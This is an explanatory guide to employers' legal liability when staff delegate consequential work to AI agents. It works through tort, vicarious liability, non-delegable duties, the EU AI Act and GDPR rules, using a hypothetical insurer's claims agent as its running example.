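# Employers' obligations when staff rely on AI agents for consequential work

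## How employees use AI agents, and who else is involved

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes steps itself, such as sending email, editing records or running code. Employees now give agents work that they used to do themselves or pass to a colleague, including work where a mistake can lose somebody money or a legal right, such as deciding an insurance claim, changing live software or drafting a court filing. The employer often did not build the agent and may never see the mistake, but a customer or a regulator will usually turn to the employer first. The employer's duties to them and to its own staff come from several bodies of law (negligence, discrimination, workplace safety and, in the European Union, an act on AI itself) and from the contract under which it bought the tool. Much of that law predates agents, and applying it requires a fairly exact idea of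 what an agent does during a working day and who else was involved.

### One claim, from instruction to report

Consider an invented insurer whose claims handlers use AI. A customer has claimed for a kitchen floor that a leaking pipe ruined.

The handler pastes the customer's letter and the policy wording into a chatbot, asks whether the policy covers the damage, and gets a written answer. Nothing changes in the claims system until the handler enters something there.

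A claims handler using an agent gives it an instruction, such as to draft decisions on the morning's water-damage claims. The agent breaks this into steps and calls tools, which are other programs that the model operates by issuing commands. One call searches the policy database for the wording in force on the day of the leak. Another reads the plumber's invoice, and another works out the excess, the part of the loss that the customer pays. Each result goes back to the model, which uses it to generate the next step, so if the invoice is missing, the agent may email the customer to ask for it. At the end, the agent saves a draft decision to the file and reports back in a few lines. Depending on the insurer's setup, the handler then approves the draft or the letter goes out without approval.

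*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes language models as "copilots" that produce content on request and agents as "autopilots" that act towards a goal with little human involvement. One of its examples is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. That instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use or when it should ask for consent. The instruction about water damage is much narrower, but it also has gaps, such as whether the agent may write to customers.

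Every tool call uses either the handler's access rights or those of an account the insurer created for the agent. If the agent works under the handler's login, the claims system may record the agent's edits as the handler's.

An early mistake can also be hard to spot later. Suppose the database search returns last year's policy wording. The agent may reason correctly from that wording in every later step, but the letter will still be wrong. Because the letter is fluent and well reasoned, a handler who reads nothing else will see no sign of the error. To find it, the handler would have to check the search, which the agent's short report may not mention.

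Chatbots and agents overlap in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, an agent that OpenAI sells for coding and other office work. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex involved an external tool, but so did 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, which the study treats as conversational. An employer that believes it has approved only a chatbot may have approved a system that also uses external tools.

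### How common this is

The same study has the best recent figure for the use of agents at work. Among people with business accounts who were active on ChatGPT or Codex over a 28-day period in mid-2026, 17.3% had used Codex. On personal accounts the share was below 1%. The 17.3% covers only one vendor's customers and includes anyone who opened Codex even once, so it is not an estimate for the whole workforce. The researchers either work for OpenAI or took part as its paid contractors. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10% of users were in effect supervising several agents, with three or more running at once at some point each week.

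Some surveys of the whole workforce cover AI of any kind, not just agents. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) draws on a representative sample of 1,106 employed adults. Twenty per cent said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. This is delegation in the ordinary sense, even if the tool is not an agent.

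### The user, the employer, the vendor and the developer

The claims handler is the user, the employee who gives the agent its task or acts on what it produces. The insurer is the employer. In AI regulation it is also the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The vendor supplies the claims tool, and the developer trained the model inside it. The division below is typical, but contracts and settings can change it.

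| Party | Controls | Can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| User (the claims handler) | The instruction; whether to check, change or approve a draft | The draft, the agent's report, and the steps if the tool displays them |
| Employer (the insurer) | Which tool staff get, what it can reach, the rules, the training, the workload | Its own claims files and complaints, and whatever logs the tool provides |
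| Vendor (the maker of the claims tool) | The agent's standing instructions, its connections to other software, what it logs | How the tool performs across many customers, as far as contracts allow |
| Developer (the maker of the model) | The model's training and safeguards; when a version changes or disappears | Requests and responses, if they pass through its service and it keeps them |

No party in the table has all the relevant information. The vendor may have heard from other insurers that its tool tends to pick up old policy wordings, but it does not know that this customer got a refusal. The insurer knows about the refusal but may take it for a one-off. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and Kolt treats it as one of the basic problems of delegating to agents. Kolt adds that monitoring, the usual remedy, may work poorly on software that operates at great speed and scale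 and makes decisions people cannot interpret.

Employers can easily underestimate the developer's continuing role. According to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic offers its most capable generally available model both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so another company may stand between the vendor and the developer. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though some customers can arrange otherwise. Many requests that its biology and cybersecurity safeguards flag go automatically to a less capable model, so the model doing the work is not always the one the customer selected. The page also lists notices about a period when customers lost access to an earlier version, Claude Fable 5.

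One company can fill two of these roles. If an employer buys ChatGPT from OpenAI, OpenAI is both vendor and developer. An employer that builds its own agent on another company's model is its own vendor. The second arrangement is rare. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026 and found that only 4% of organisations had developed AI tools internally. It also found that 8% of workers use AI for their work although their organisation has not rolled it out. SHRM counts this as unapproved use, which may be too strong, since some of those employers probably have no position on it. Either way, the employer's row of the table is nearly empty because the employer did not choose the tool and has no logs.

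### Which work is consequential, and whom an error hurts

Work is consequential if an error in it can seriously harm someone's finances, rights, health or safety, or the firm itself. The difficulty of the task and the seniority of the person doing it do not matter. The same agent may well do both consequential and inconsequential work. For example, a meeting summary is normally harmless, but it is consequential if it goes into an employee's disciplinary file.

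Different law applies depending on who suffers the harm. If an insurer's AI agent refuses a valid claim, the customer bears the loss and can complain, sue or go to a regulator. If the agent pays a claim that the policy excludes, the insurer loses its own money. It can recover that money only if the recipient must repay it or the contract with the vendor provides a remedy.

Harm to the worker is easier to overlook. It includes blame for an agent's mistake and the strain of keeping up with the volume of work that agents make possible. In SHRM's survey, 54% of respondents said the pace of work had risen since AI tools arrived, and half said the tools had raised performance expectations. These are workers' impressions and do not establish injury, but they are relevant to whether a handler has time to read what the agent wrote.

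### Good enough to delegate and still often wrong

The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's own table, and two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

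That enormous change in thirteen months largely explains why employees delegate. But the best of these agents still fell short of the professional standard on 58.7% of projects. That figure isn't an error rate for insurance claims, because freelance projects are long and loosely specified, and a result can miss the standard without hurting anyone. The insurer has to measure the error rate on its own claims. Agents do better on narrower work. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. Its *AI adoption and use* reports that the models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail in the more open-ended parts.

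Suppose it has done so. The figures in this example are invented. The agent drafts 400 claim decisions a day, of which 4% are wrong, and each uncorrected error costs the customer or the insurer an average of €500. That gives 400 × 0.04 = 16 wrong decisions a day and, if nobody catches any of them, a daily loss of 16 × €500 = €8,000. Over 250 working days, this comes to 4,000 errors and €2 million. Individual losses may differ widely from the average, since most of the errors might concern small sums while one refusal leaves a family unable to repair its home.

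Most managers would want to use an agent that is right 96% of the time and answers in seconds. It may even make fewer errors than the handlers, whose own error rate the insurer might never have measured. But even an agent that rarely errs on any single step can have a 4% error rate. If a decision needs ten steps and each is right 99.6% of the time, independently of the others and with no later correction, the whole decision is right only about 96% of the time (0.996 to the tenth power). Better models may not reduce the number of errors either, because firms give them more to do. If the error rate halves but the volume triples, the insurer has 24 wrong decisions a day instead of 16. The agent's mistakes may also be alike, because it can repeat one misreading of a clause on every claim where the clause applies, whereas a handler's misreading affects only that handler's claims.

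Two surveys give mixed evidence on whether workers catch such errors, and neither measured how many they missed. Epoch AI found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. In SHRM's survey, 65% of workers reported putting moderate to significant effort into reviewing and editing AI output, and they estimated that they spent about four hours a week on average fixing it. These findings can both be true, since a worker may review a draft carefully and find nothing to correct.

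### Duty, liability and discipline

A duty is something a person or firm must do, whether or not anything goes wrong. Liability determines who pays if something does go wrong. Discipline is what the employer then does to the employee, from a warning to dismissal. People confuse the three after an error, usually by asking whose fault it was, but the party that had the duty, the party that pays and the employee who is disciplined can be different.

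In the kitchen floor example, the agent drafted a refusal based on the wrong policy wording, the handler approved it, and the customer can show that the right wording covered the leak. The insurer will have to pay the claim because it owes it under the policy. If the handler's carelessness caused the customer further loss, the insurer may have to pay for that too, even if its managers did nothing wrong, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work (vicarious liability). Whether the insurer also failed in a duty of its own depends on how it chose the tool, what it taught the handler and how much time it allowed. Whether the handler deserves a warning is a separate question. If one person has to clear all 400 drafts in an eight-hour day, they have 72 seconds for each, and a warning would punish them for a workload that the insurer set.

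An employee can also break the employer's rules without causing any loss. If a handler uploads customers' medical records to an unapproved agent, but nothing leaks and every decision turns out right, the customers may have little to claim for. The employer may still discipline the handler, and a regulator may still ask the insurer why its systems let the records out.

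## When the employer is liable to people outside the firm

In England and most of the United States, people outside the firm who are harmed by an AI agent's error must rely on contract, if they have one with the employer, or on tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation. They have no special claim for harm by AI. In tort, the outcome depends heavily on who was careless.

Another mistake in the letter about the kitchen floor shows why. Suppose the letter refuses the claim but also says that an electrician found the kitchen wiring safe, which the agent took from a report on a different house. The handler approves the letter without opening the report, the customer turns the power back on, and the customer's lodger gets an electric shock. The customer, who has lost money, has a contract with the insurer, but the injured lodger does not.

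### A careless employee

Lord Burrows (2023) restated the English law of vicarious liability in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*. The case concerned a rape by an elder of a religious congregation, but the same rules apply to a careless claims handler. The employer's liability rests on the employee's tort, so the lodger must first prove that the handler owed the lodger a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable claims handler and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury.

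The court then asks whether the relationship between the wrongdoer and the firm is employment or something close to it, based on factors such as pay, control and how integral the work is to the organisation. A firm is not vicariously liable for a true independent contractor. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for alleged sexual assaults by a doctor who examined its job applicants, because the doctor ran a separate practice. A freelance loss adjuster who works for several insurers and brings their own AI agent might fall outside the rule for the same reason.

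Finally, the claimant must show a connection between the wrong and the employee's authorised tasks that is close enough for a court to treat the wrong fairly as part of the job. The employer is not liable merely because the wrong would never have happened without the job. In the UK Supreme Court case *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), Andrew Skelton was an auditor at a supermarket chain whose task was to send the entire workforce's payroll data to the firm's external auditors. He did so, but kept a copy and later put it online in revenge for a disciplinary warning. The chain was not vicariously liable because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta. Similarly, an employer would probably not be vicariously liable if an employee used an AI agent to publish customers' records out of spite.

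The Privy Council applied these rules as recently as 2026, in an appeal from the Bahamas about an immigration officer who had abused a power to detain people. It held the officer's employers liable (Millar, *BXB applied by Privy Council*).

The lodger would have little trouble proving the relationship or the connection, because the insurer employs the handler and approving letters is the handler's job. The dispute would be about whether the handler was careless. Approving a statement about electrical safety without opening the report it was based on looks careless. But if the handler had opened the report and found no address on it to compare, a court might find no fault, and vicarious liability would then fail.

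This route is poorly suited to the customer's refused claim. When the only loss is financial, English courts usually require that the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, and a handler working through a stack of drafts has probably not done so personally. The customer has little need for this route anyway, because the policy itself obliges the insurer to pay. Section 13A of the Insurance Act 2015 also allows damages if an insurer takes unreasonably long to pay, but not merely because it withholds payment while it has reasonable grounds to dispute the claim. Whether an agent's misreading of the policy could ever count as reasonable grounds is an open question.

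American law reaches similar results. The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Under section 2.04, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Section 7.07 defines that scope as work the employer has assigned, or a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside it if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. This rule gives more weight to the employee's purpose than the English one, but it would still cover the handler's letter and probably not Skelton's act of revenge.

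### The AI agent is not an employee

An employer cannot be vicariously liable for the AI agent itself, because an "agent" in law is a person who acts on someone else's behalf. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and its malfunction like that of any other tool.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same view in a legal statement on liability for AI harms under the law of England and Wales. The Taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's reasoning that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. AI has no legal personality, so an employer cannot be vicariously liable for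 it, but can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses it. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the analysis of such misuse is the same as for any other wrong by a member of staff.

The statement does not bind any court, and few cases on AI have tested it yet. It may still influence judges. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

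### A careless employer

An employer can also be liable for its own negligence, whether or not any individual employee was at fault. Section 7.05 of the *Restatement* covers harm caused by carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the people who act for the firm. A claimant who blames the firm's choice of software would rely on the general law of negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, for example, summarises that state's rule as responsibility for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care or skill.

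The lodger would have to prove that the insurer owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the injury. The duty should be fairly easy to establish where a false assurance about wiring led to physical injury. A court would look at what the insurer did before the letter went out to decide whether it broke that duty. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists three matters from the Taskforce's statement: which AI the firm tested and deployed, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports more specific failings for professionals, including poor due diligence, ignorance of the tool's limitations, too little testing for the task and weak human oversight.

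The hypothetical insurer's figures, 16 wrong drafts out of 400 a day and 72 seconds to review each draft, could be used against it in a negligence case. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, using Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size.

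Suppose that five more minutes on each draft would catch half of the errors, and that a reviewer costs €40 an hour. For 400 drafts a day, the extra checking would take about 33 hours and cost roughly €1,330. It would prevent eight errors averaging €500 each, or €4,000 in losses. The insurer would bear some of those losses itself, and that share does not count towards a duty to others. But even if customers bear only half, the insurer saves €1,330 a day by skipping checks that would spare them €2,000 in losses.

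Courts seldom have figures this precise, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. They also look at what comparable firms do. Mandagere notes that industry guidance and expert evidence will be a "useful yardstick". Not using AI can also expose an employer to liability. The Taskforce's examples include a radiologist who fails to use a highly effective and affordable system for finding tumours.

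Proving what caused the injury may be harder than proving carelessness. The lodger has to show that the shock would not have happened if the insurer had taken proper care, but cannot see which report the agent opened or why. The Taskforce suggests that if the insurer should have kept logs and did not, a court may judge the lodger's evidence generously and the insurer's critically. The court did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where the defendant's breach of duty had made the claim hard to prove.

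An expert could also rerun the task to see what the agent does, although the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. If several parties' carelessness combined to cause one injury, the lodger may only need to show that the insurer's carelessness materially contributed to it. Damages fall if the injured person was careless too, for instance if the lodger used the socket after seeing water drip from it.

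### Duties that stay with the employer

Some duties are non-delegable, meaning the employer stays liable even if it gave the work to someone else. Lord Sumption (2013) set out the conditions for this in *Woodland v Essex County Council*. A ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The education authority was not vicariously liable for the swimming teacher and the lifeguard because they worked for an outside contractor, but the Supreme Court held that its duty to the child covered their negligence.

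Sumption identified five features of such cases. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent. A relationship that existed before the accident puts the claimant in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty. The defendant has delegated an integral part of that duty to a third party, along with the care or control that goes with it. The third party was negligent in performing the delegated task.

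Hospitals are the clearest example for AI. The Taskforce imagines a National Health Service (NHS) trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust took on. The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *New tech old law part 2*), but the patient does not have to wait for the outcome. Employers owe their own staff the same kind of duty, to provide a safe system of work.

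The hypothetical insurer probably owes no such duty to the customer or the lodger, who depend on its decision but are not in its care. Sumption treated these duties as exceptional. Even hospitals do not owe them to everyone. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust*, a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's work on a tissue sample, because the person concerned was not its patient.

Even a non-delegable duty may leave a patient without a claim. Mishcon de Reya reports that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. But Lord Sumption's fifth feature in *Woodland* requires negligence by the third party, and software cannot be negligent. In the NHS example, the negligence can be the developer's. If the developer was not negligent either, a court would have to reject the claim or treat the tool's error as if a person had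 made it. Treating the error that way would extend *Woodland*, and no English court has yet done so.

### When nobody was careless

An agent can make a harmful mistake even when the handler checked the draft, the insurer tested the tool and the vendor built it competently. English tort law then usually gives the injured person no remedy. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that, outside the narrow field of product liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if no one is at fault. The table applies this to the lodger and to a hospital patient harmed by a diagnostic tool.

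| Who was careless | Lodger's claim against the insurer | Patient's claim against the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| An employee, by approving output without checking it | Succeeds through vicarious liability | Succeeds through vicarious liability |
| The employer, by allowing too little time or skipping tests | Succeeds through direct negligence | Succeeds through direct negligence |
| Only the vendor | Probably fails; the lodger must sue the vendor | Probably succeeds, because the duty is non-delegable |
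| Nobody | Probably fails | Uncertain |

In the same statement, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields report this as part of the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the AI's own act breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. On that reading, the claimant must still prove that someone was careless, although the sentence read alone comes close to liability without fault and so seems to contradict the bottom row.

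An employer that knows its agent's error rate can foresee mistakes, but that does not settle whether it was negligent. If an insurer has measured a 4% error rate for its agent and a 6% error rate for handlers working unaided, it could argue that using the agent was the more careful choice. The argument would be weaker if the agent's rarer mistakes did more damage, as a false statement about wiring might.

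Contract law covers some losses that occur even though everyone was careful. For example, a customer can enforce an insurance policy because the insurer promised to pay for covered damage. A contract for services often gives less protection, because an accountant or surveyor normally promises reasonable care, not a correct result. They are still responsible for the care taken by whoever they use to do the work.

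An employer may also be liable for false statements made by an AI agent. If the agent's letter wrongly accused the plumber of forging the invoice, the plumber could sue for defamation, which in England does not require proof of carelessness. The court would have to treat the insurer as a publisher of the letter. The Taskforce thinks this more likely if the firm reviews the AI's output before publication, or deploys the AI to publish statements to the public as part of its business. Whittaker points out that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed, so leaving the letters unread is not necessarily safer.

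If a false statement leads someone to enter a contract, section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 shifts the burden of proof to the party that made it. That party must show that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true, which may be difficult if nobody at the firm read it.

### "We had banned that tool"

SHRM's survey found that staff use AI their employers never approved, so an employer may argue in its defence that it had prohibited the use. English courts were dealing with that argument by 1862. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival company's bus to obstruct it. The driver's employer had given its drivers a card forbidding this, but it was still liable, after the judge told the jury to ask whether the driver had acted for the employer's purposes or only for the driver's own.

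A milkman's employer lost on similar grounds in 1975. In *Rose v Plenty*, as reported by Case Judgments, the milkman had orders not to carry passengers or use children as helpers, but he took on a 13-year-old boy, who was hurt when the milkman drove carelessly. The prohibition only restricted how the milkman could do his job, without changing what the job was.

Prohibiting an act can protect an employer from vicarious liability if the prohibition limits what the employee's job includes. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), the employer was not vicariously liable when a bus conductor drove a bus inside a garage and crushed a colleague. The conductor knew that conductors were forbidden to drive. Yet in *London County Council v Cattermoles Garages Ltd* (1953), an employer was liable for a garage hand who drove without a licence and against express orders. The outcomes probably differed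 because the garage hand's job already included moving vehicles by pushing them, whereas moving buses was not part of the conductor's job.

A handler who pastes a claim into a forbidden chatbot and sends the customer its answer is in much the same position as the milkman, because deciding claims is the handler's job and the chatbot is a forbidden way of doing it. A receptionist who has no authority over claims and uses an agent to clear a backlog of them is closer to the conductor. Even then, the insurer would owe the customer any valid claim under the policy. The American position is similar. The commentary to section 7.07 of the *Restatement* explains that disobeying instructions does not in itself put conduct outside the scope of employment.

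A ban is more useful in defending against a claim of direct negligence. It is evidence of reasonable care if the employer explained it, enforced it and gave staff a workable alternative. But if managers knew that half the department ignored it, a claimant can use the ban to show that the firm recognised the danger and did little about it.

### "The AI did it on its own"

California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section covers employers because it applies to defendants who "used" AI. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

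AB 316 leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, so employers are not liable for every error. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, also lists evidence that other parties were at fault as a defence. An insurer in California could not defend itself by arguing that the agent chose the wrong electrician's report on its own, but it could still argue that it took ordinary care or that the vendor should bear part of the blame.

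English law has no equivalent statute, but the Taskforce reaches a similar position by comparing autonomous AI with a child. Mandagere explains that even a child's deliberate act usually does not break the chain of causation, so an adult who carelessly leaves a child with matches remains responsible for a fire the child starts.

Air Canada tried a version of the defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

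Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. Its decisions do not bind other courts, and it said little about what reasonable care with a chatbot would involve.

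On May 28, 2026, a German court, the Regional Court Munich I, went further and held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. German law had previously shielded search engines from much of the liability for other people's content, but the court refused to extend that protection to them.

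PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that a Munich court denied Google host privilege for AI Overviews because the summaries use their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that people can check the sources themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

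The ruling is an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It does not award damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Google also built and runs the system, whereas most employers buy theirs, so they could argue that the court's reasoning does not apply to them.

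The insurer would find it difficult to make that argument about a letter on its own letterhead. In the Taskforce's view, a firm is more likely to be liable for a chatbot's statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf or adopts what the chatbot produces. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise firms to tell users that a chatbot is AI and may be wrong. Such a general warning would do little for a customer who received a formal decision and had no other way to learn whether the wiring was safe.

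## Which AI, discrimination and sector laws apply to the employer

A court hears a negligence claim only after someone has suffered harm, but regulators can enforce statutes on AI, data protection, discrimination and financial services even if no error has caused harm. Most duties under these statutes depend on how the AI is used, so an employer has to list what its staff use agents for, not just which products it has bought. If an agent both drafts claim decisions and ranks job applicants, the list needs a separate entry for each use.

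For each use of an agent, the employer notes whom the decision affects, where they live, what data the agent reads and how much a human contributes to the decision. The employer can then classify the use under each law and identify the duties that follow.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The insurer is a deployer under the EU AI Act because its handlers use the agent under its authority, even though it bought the agent from another company. An employer outside the EU is also a deployer if the agent's output is used in the EU.

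Most of a deployer's duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether the system is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and the administration of justice. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that list is exhaustive. Many systems used for consequential work are therefore not high-risk under the Act, however much damage an error could do.

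| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment and selection |
| Assigns work to staff according to their past behaviour | Yes | Annex III lists this form of worker management |
| Prices life or health insurance for individuals | Yes | Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for these two kinds of cover |
| Decides whether a life or health insurance claim is valid | Probably not | The draft guidelines treat claims handling as a separate activity |
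| Decides motor or home insurance claims | No | Annex III does not list these kinds of cover |
| Assesses entitlement to essential public benefits for an authority | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Drafts a lawyer's court filing | No | Annex III covers help for judges, not for the parties |
| Changes an online shop's live software, or drafts an internal report | No | Neither is on the list |

The agent that handled the kitchen floor claim is therefore not high-risk. If the same insurer sells health insurance, the agent that sets the premium is high-risk, but the one that refuses to pay for an operation is not. The Commission reasons that a claims system checks whether a claim is valid under the policy or how much to pay, and does not assess the customer's risk. The refusal may well hurt the customer more than a higher premium would, and the Commission concedes in the draft that claims decisions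 can affect a person's ability to benefit from their insurance.

The boundary could also be hard to apply to an agent with a broad task. The draft counts revoking cover as part of risk assessment. If an agent reviews a life insurance claim, finds that the customer misdescribed their health and recommends cancelling the policy, it has arguably moved from handling a claim to reassessing a risk. The guidelines may change before the Commission adopts them. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of European actuaries' response to the consultation, points out that the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall under the Act.

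A use stays on the high-risk list even if an employee approves every output. The vendor can claim an exemption only if the system performs a limited task, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory one, and does not profile people. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that scores the applicants would not. Under the draft guidelines, a firm also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents, because agents count as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

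Classification depends on the purpose intended by the system's provider, usually the vendor. If a human-resources manager starts using a purchased general-purpose office agent to rank applicants, the employer may inadvertently have changed the agent's intended purpose and, under Article 25, become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then owe much heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the original provider must now help the new provider by supplying documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing.

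### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, such as an insurer that uses an agent to price life cover. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the full text.

The insurer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the vendor's instructions for use. If those instructions exclude applicants over 75 because the vendor never tested the system on them, an underwriter who uses it to price a policy for an 80-year-old breaches the instructions. The insurer could prevent this by blocking such applications from the system.

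The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An underwriter has little authority if they need a manager's permission to depart from the agent's price, and little support if they have no time to open the medical file.

The insurer must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An agent fetches much of its own data, so the insurer controls the input mainly by choosing which databases to connect.

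The insurer must also monitor the system. If the insurer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately notify the vendor first and then the other parties, including that authority. Financial institutions satisfy the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

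The insurer must keep, for at least six months, any automatic system logs it controls. If an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the insurer may have no logs to keep unless it has negotiated access to them.

Finally, the insurer must tell customers that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, it must also inform the workers who will be subject to it, and their representatives. This duty would apply if an agent evaluated the underwriters' performance. It does not apply to the pricing agent, because the underwriters use that agent but are not subject to it.

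Article 27 also requires public bodies, banks that assess creditworthiness, and insurers that price life or health cover to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who the system might harm and what the organisation would do about it.

### The delay to December 2027, and the penalties

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that an amending regulation in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the reason was that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

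Other parts of the Act already apply, including a softened duty to support staff's AI literacy and the rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI system. If the claims agent emails customers to ask for invoices, the insurer should check that its vendor has built in that disclosure.

According to the Commission's draft, systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An employer should not count on this exemption for an agent, because vendors often replace the underlying models, and a new model could well be a significant change.

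The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower.

### Decisions that rest on automation alone

EU data protection law covers the claims agent however the AI Act classifies it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, well before the AI Act, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an insurance claim almost certainly has such effects.

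The employer can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. An insurer that employs claims handlers would struggle to show that full automation is "necessary".

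Whether the insurer's decisions are solely automated depends on what its handlers actually do. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that token review does not count as human involvement. If a handler has 72 seconds per draft and approves nearly all of them, the review is close to token. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. A customer could make the same argument about an agent's draft refusal.

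Health claims face a stricter rule, because an employer can base a solely automated decision on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under legislation that serves a substantial public interest. This is the main legal difference between the insurer's health and motor claims, since neither is high-risk under the AI Act. But a motor claim for a broken leg also involves health data, so the insurer has to sort claims by whether the file contains health data rather than by type of policy.

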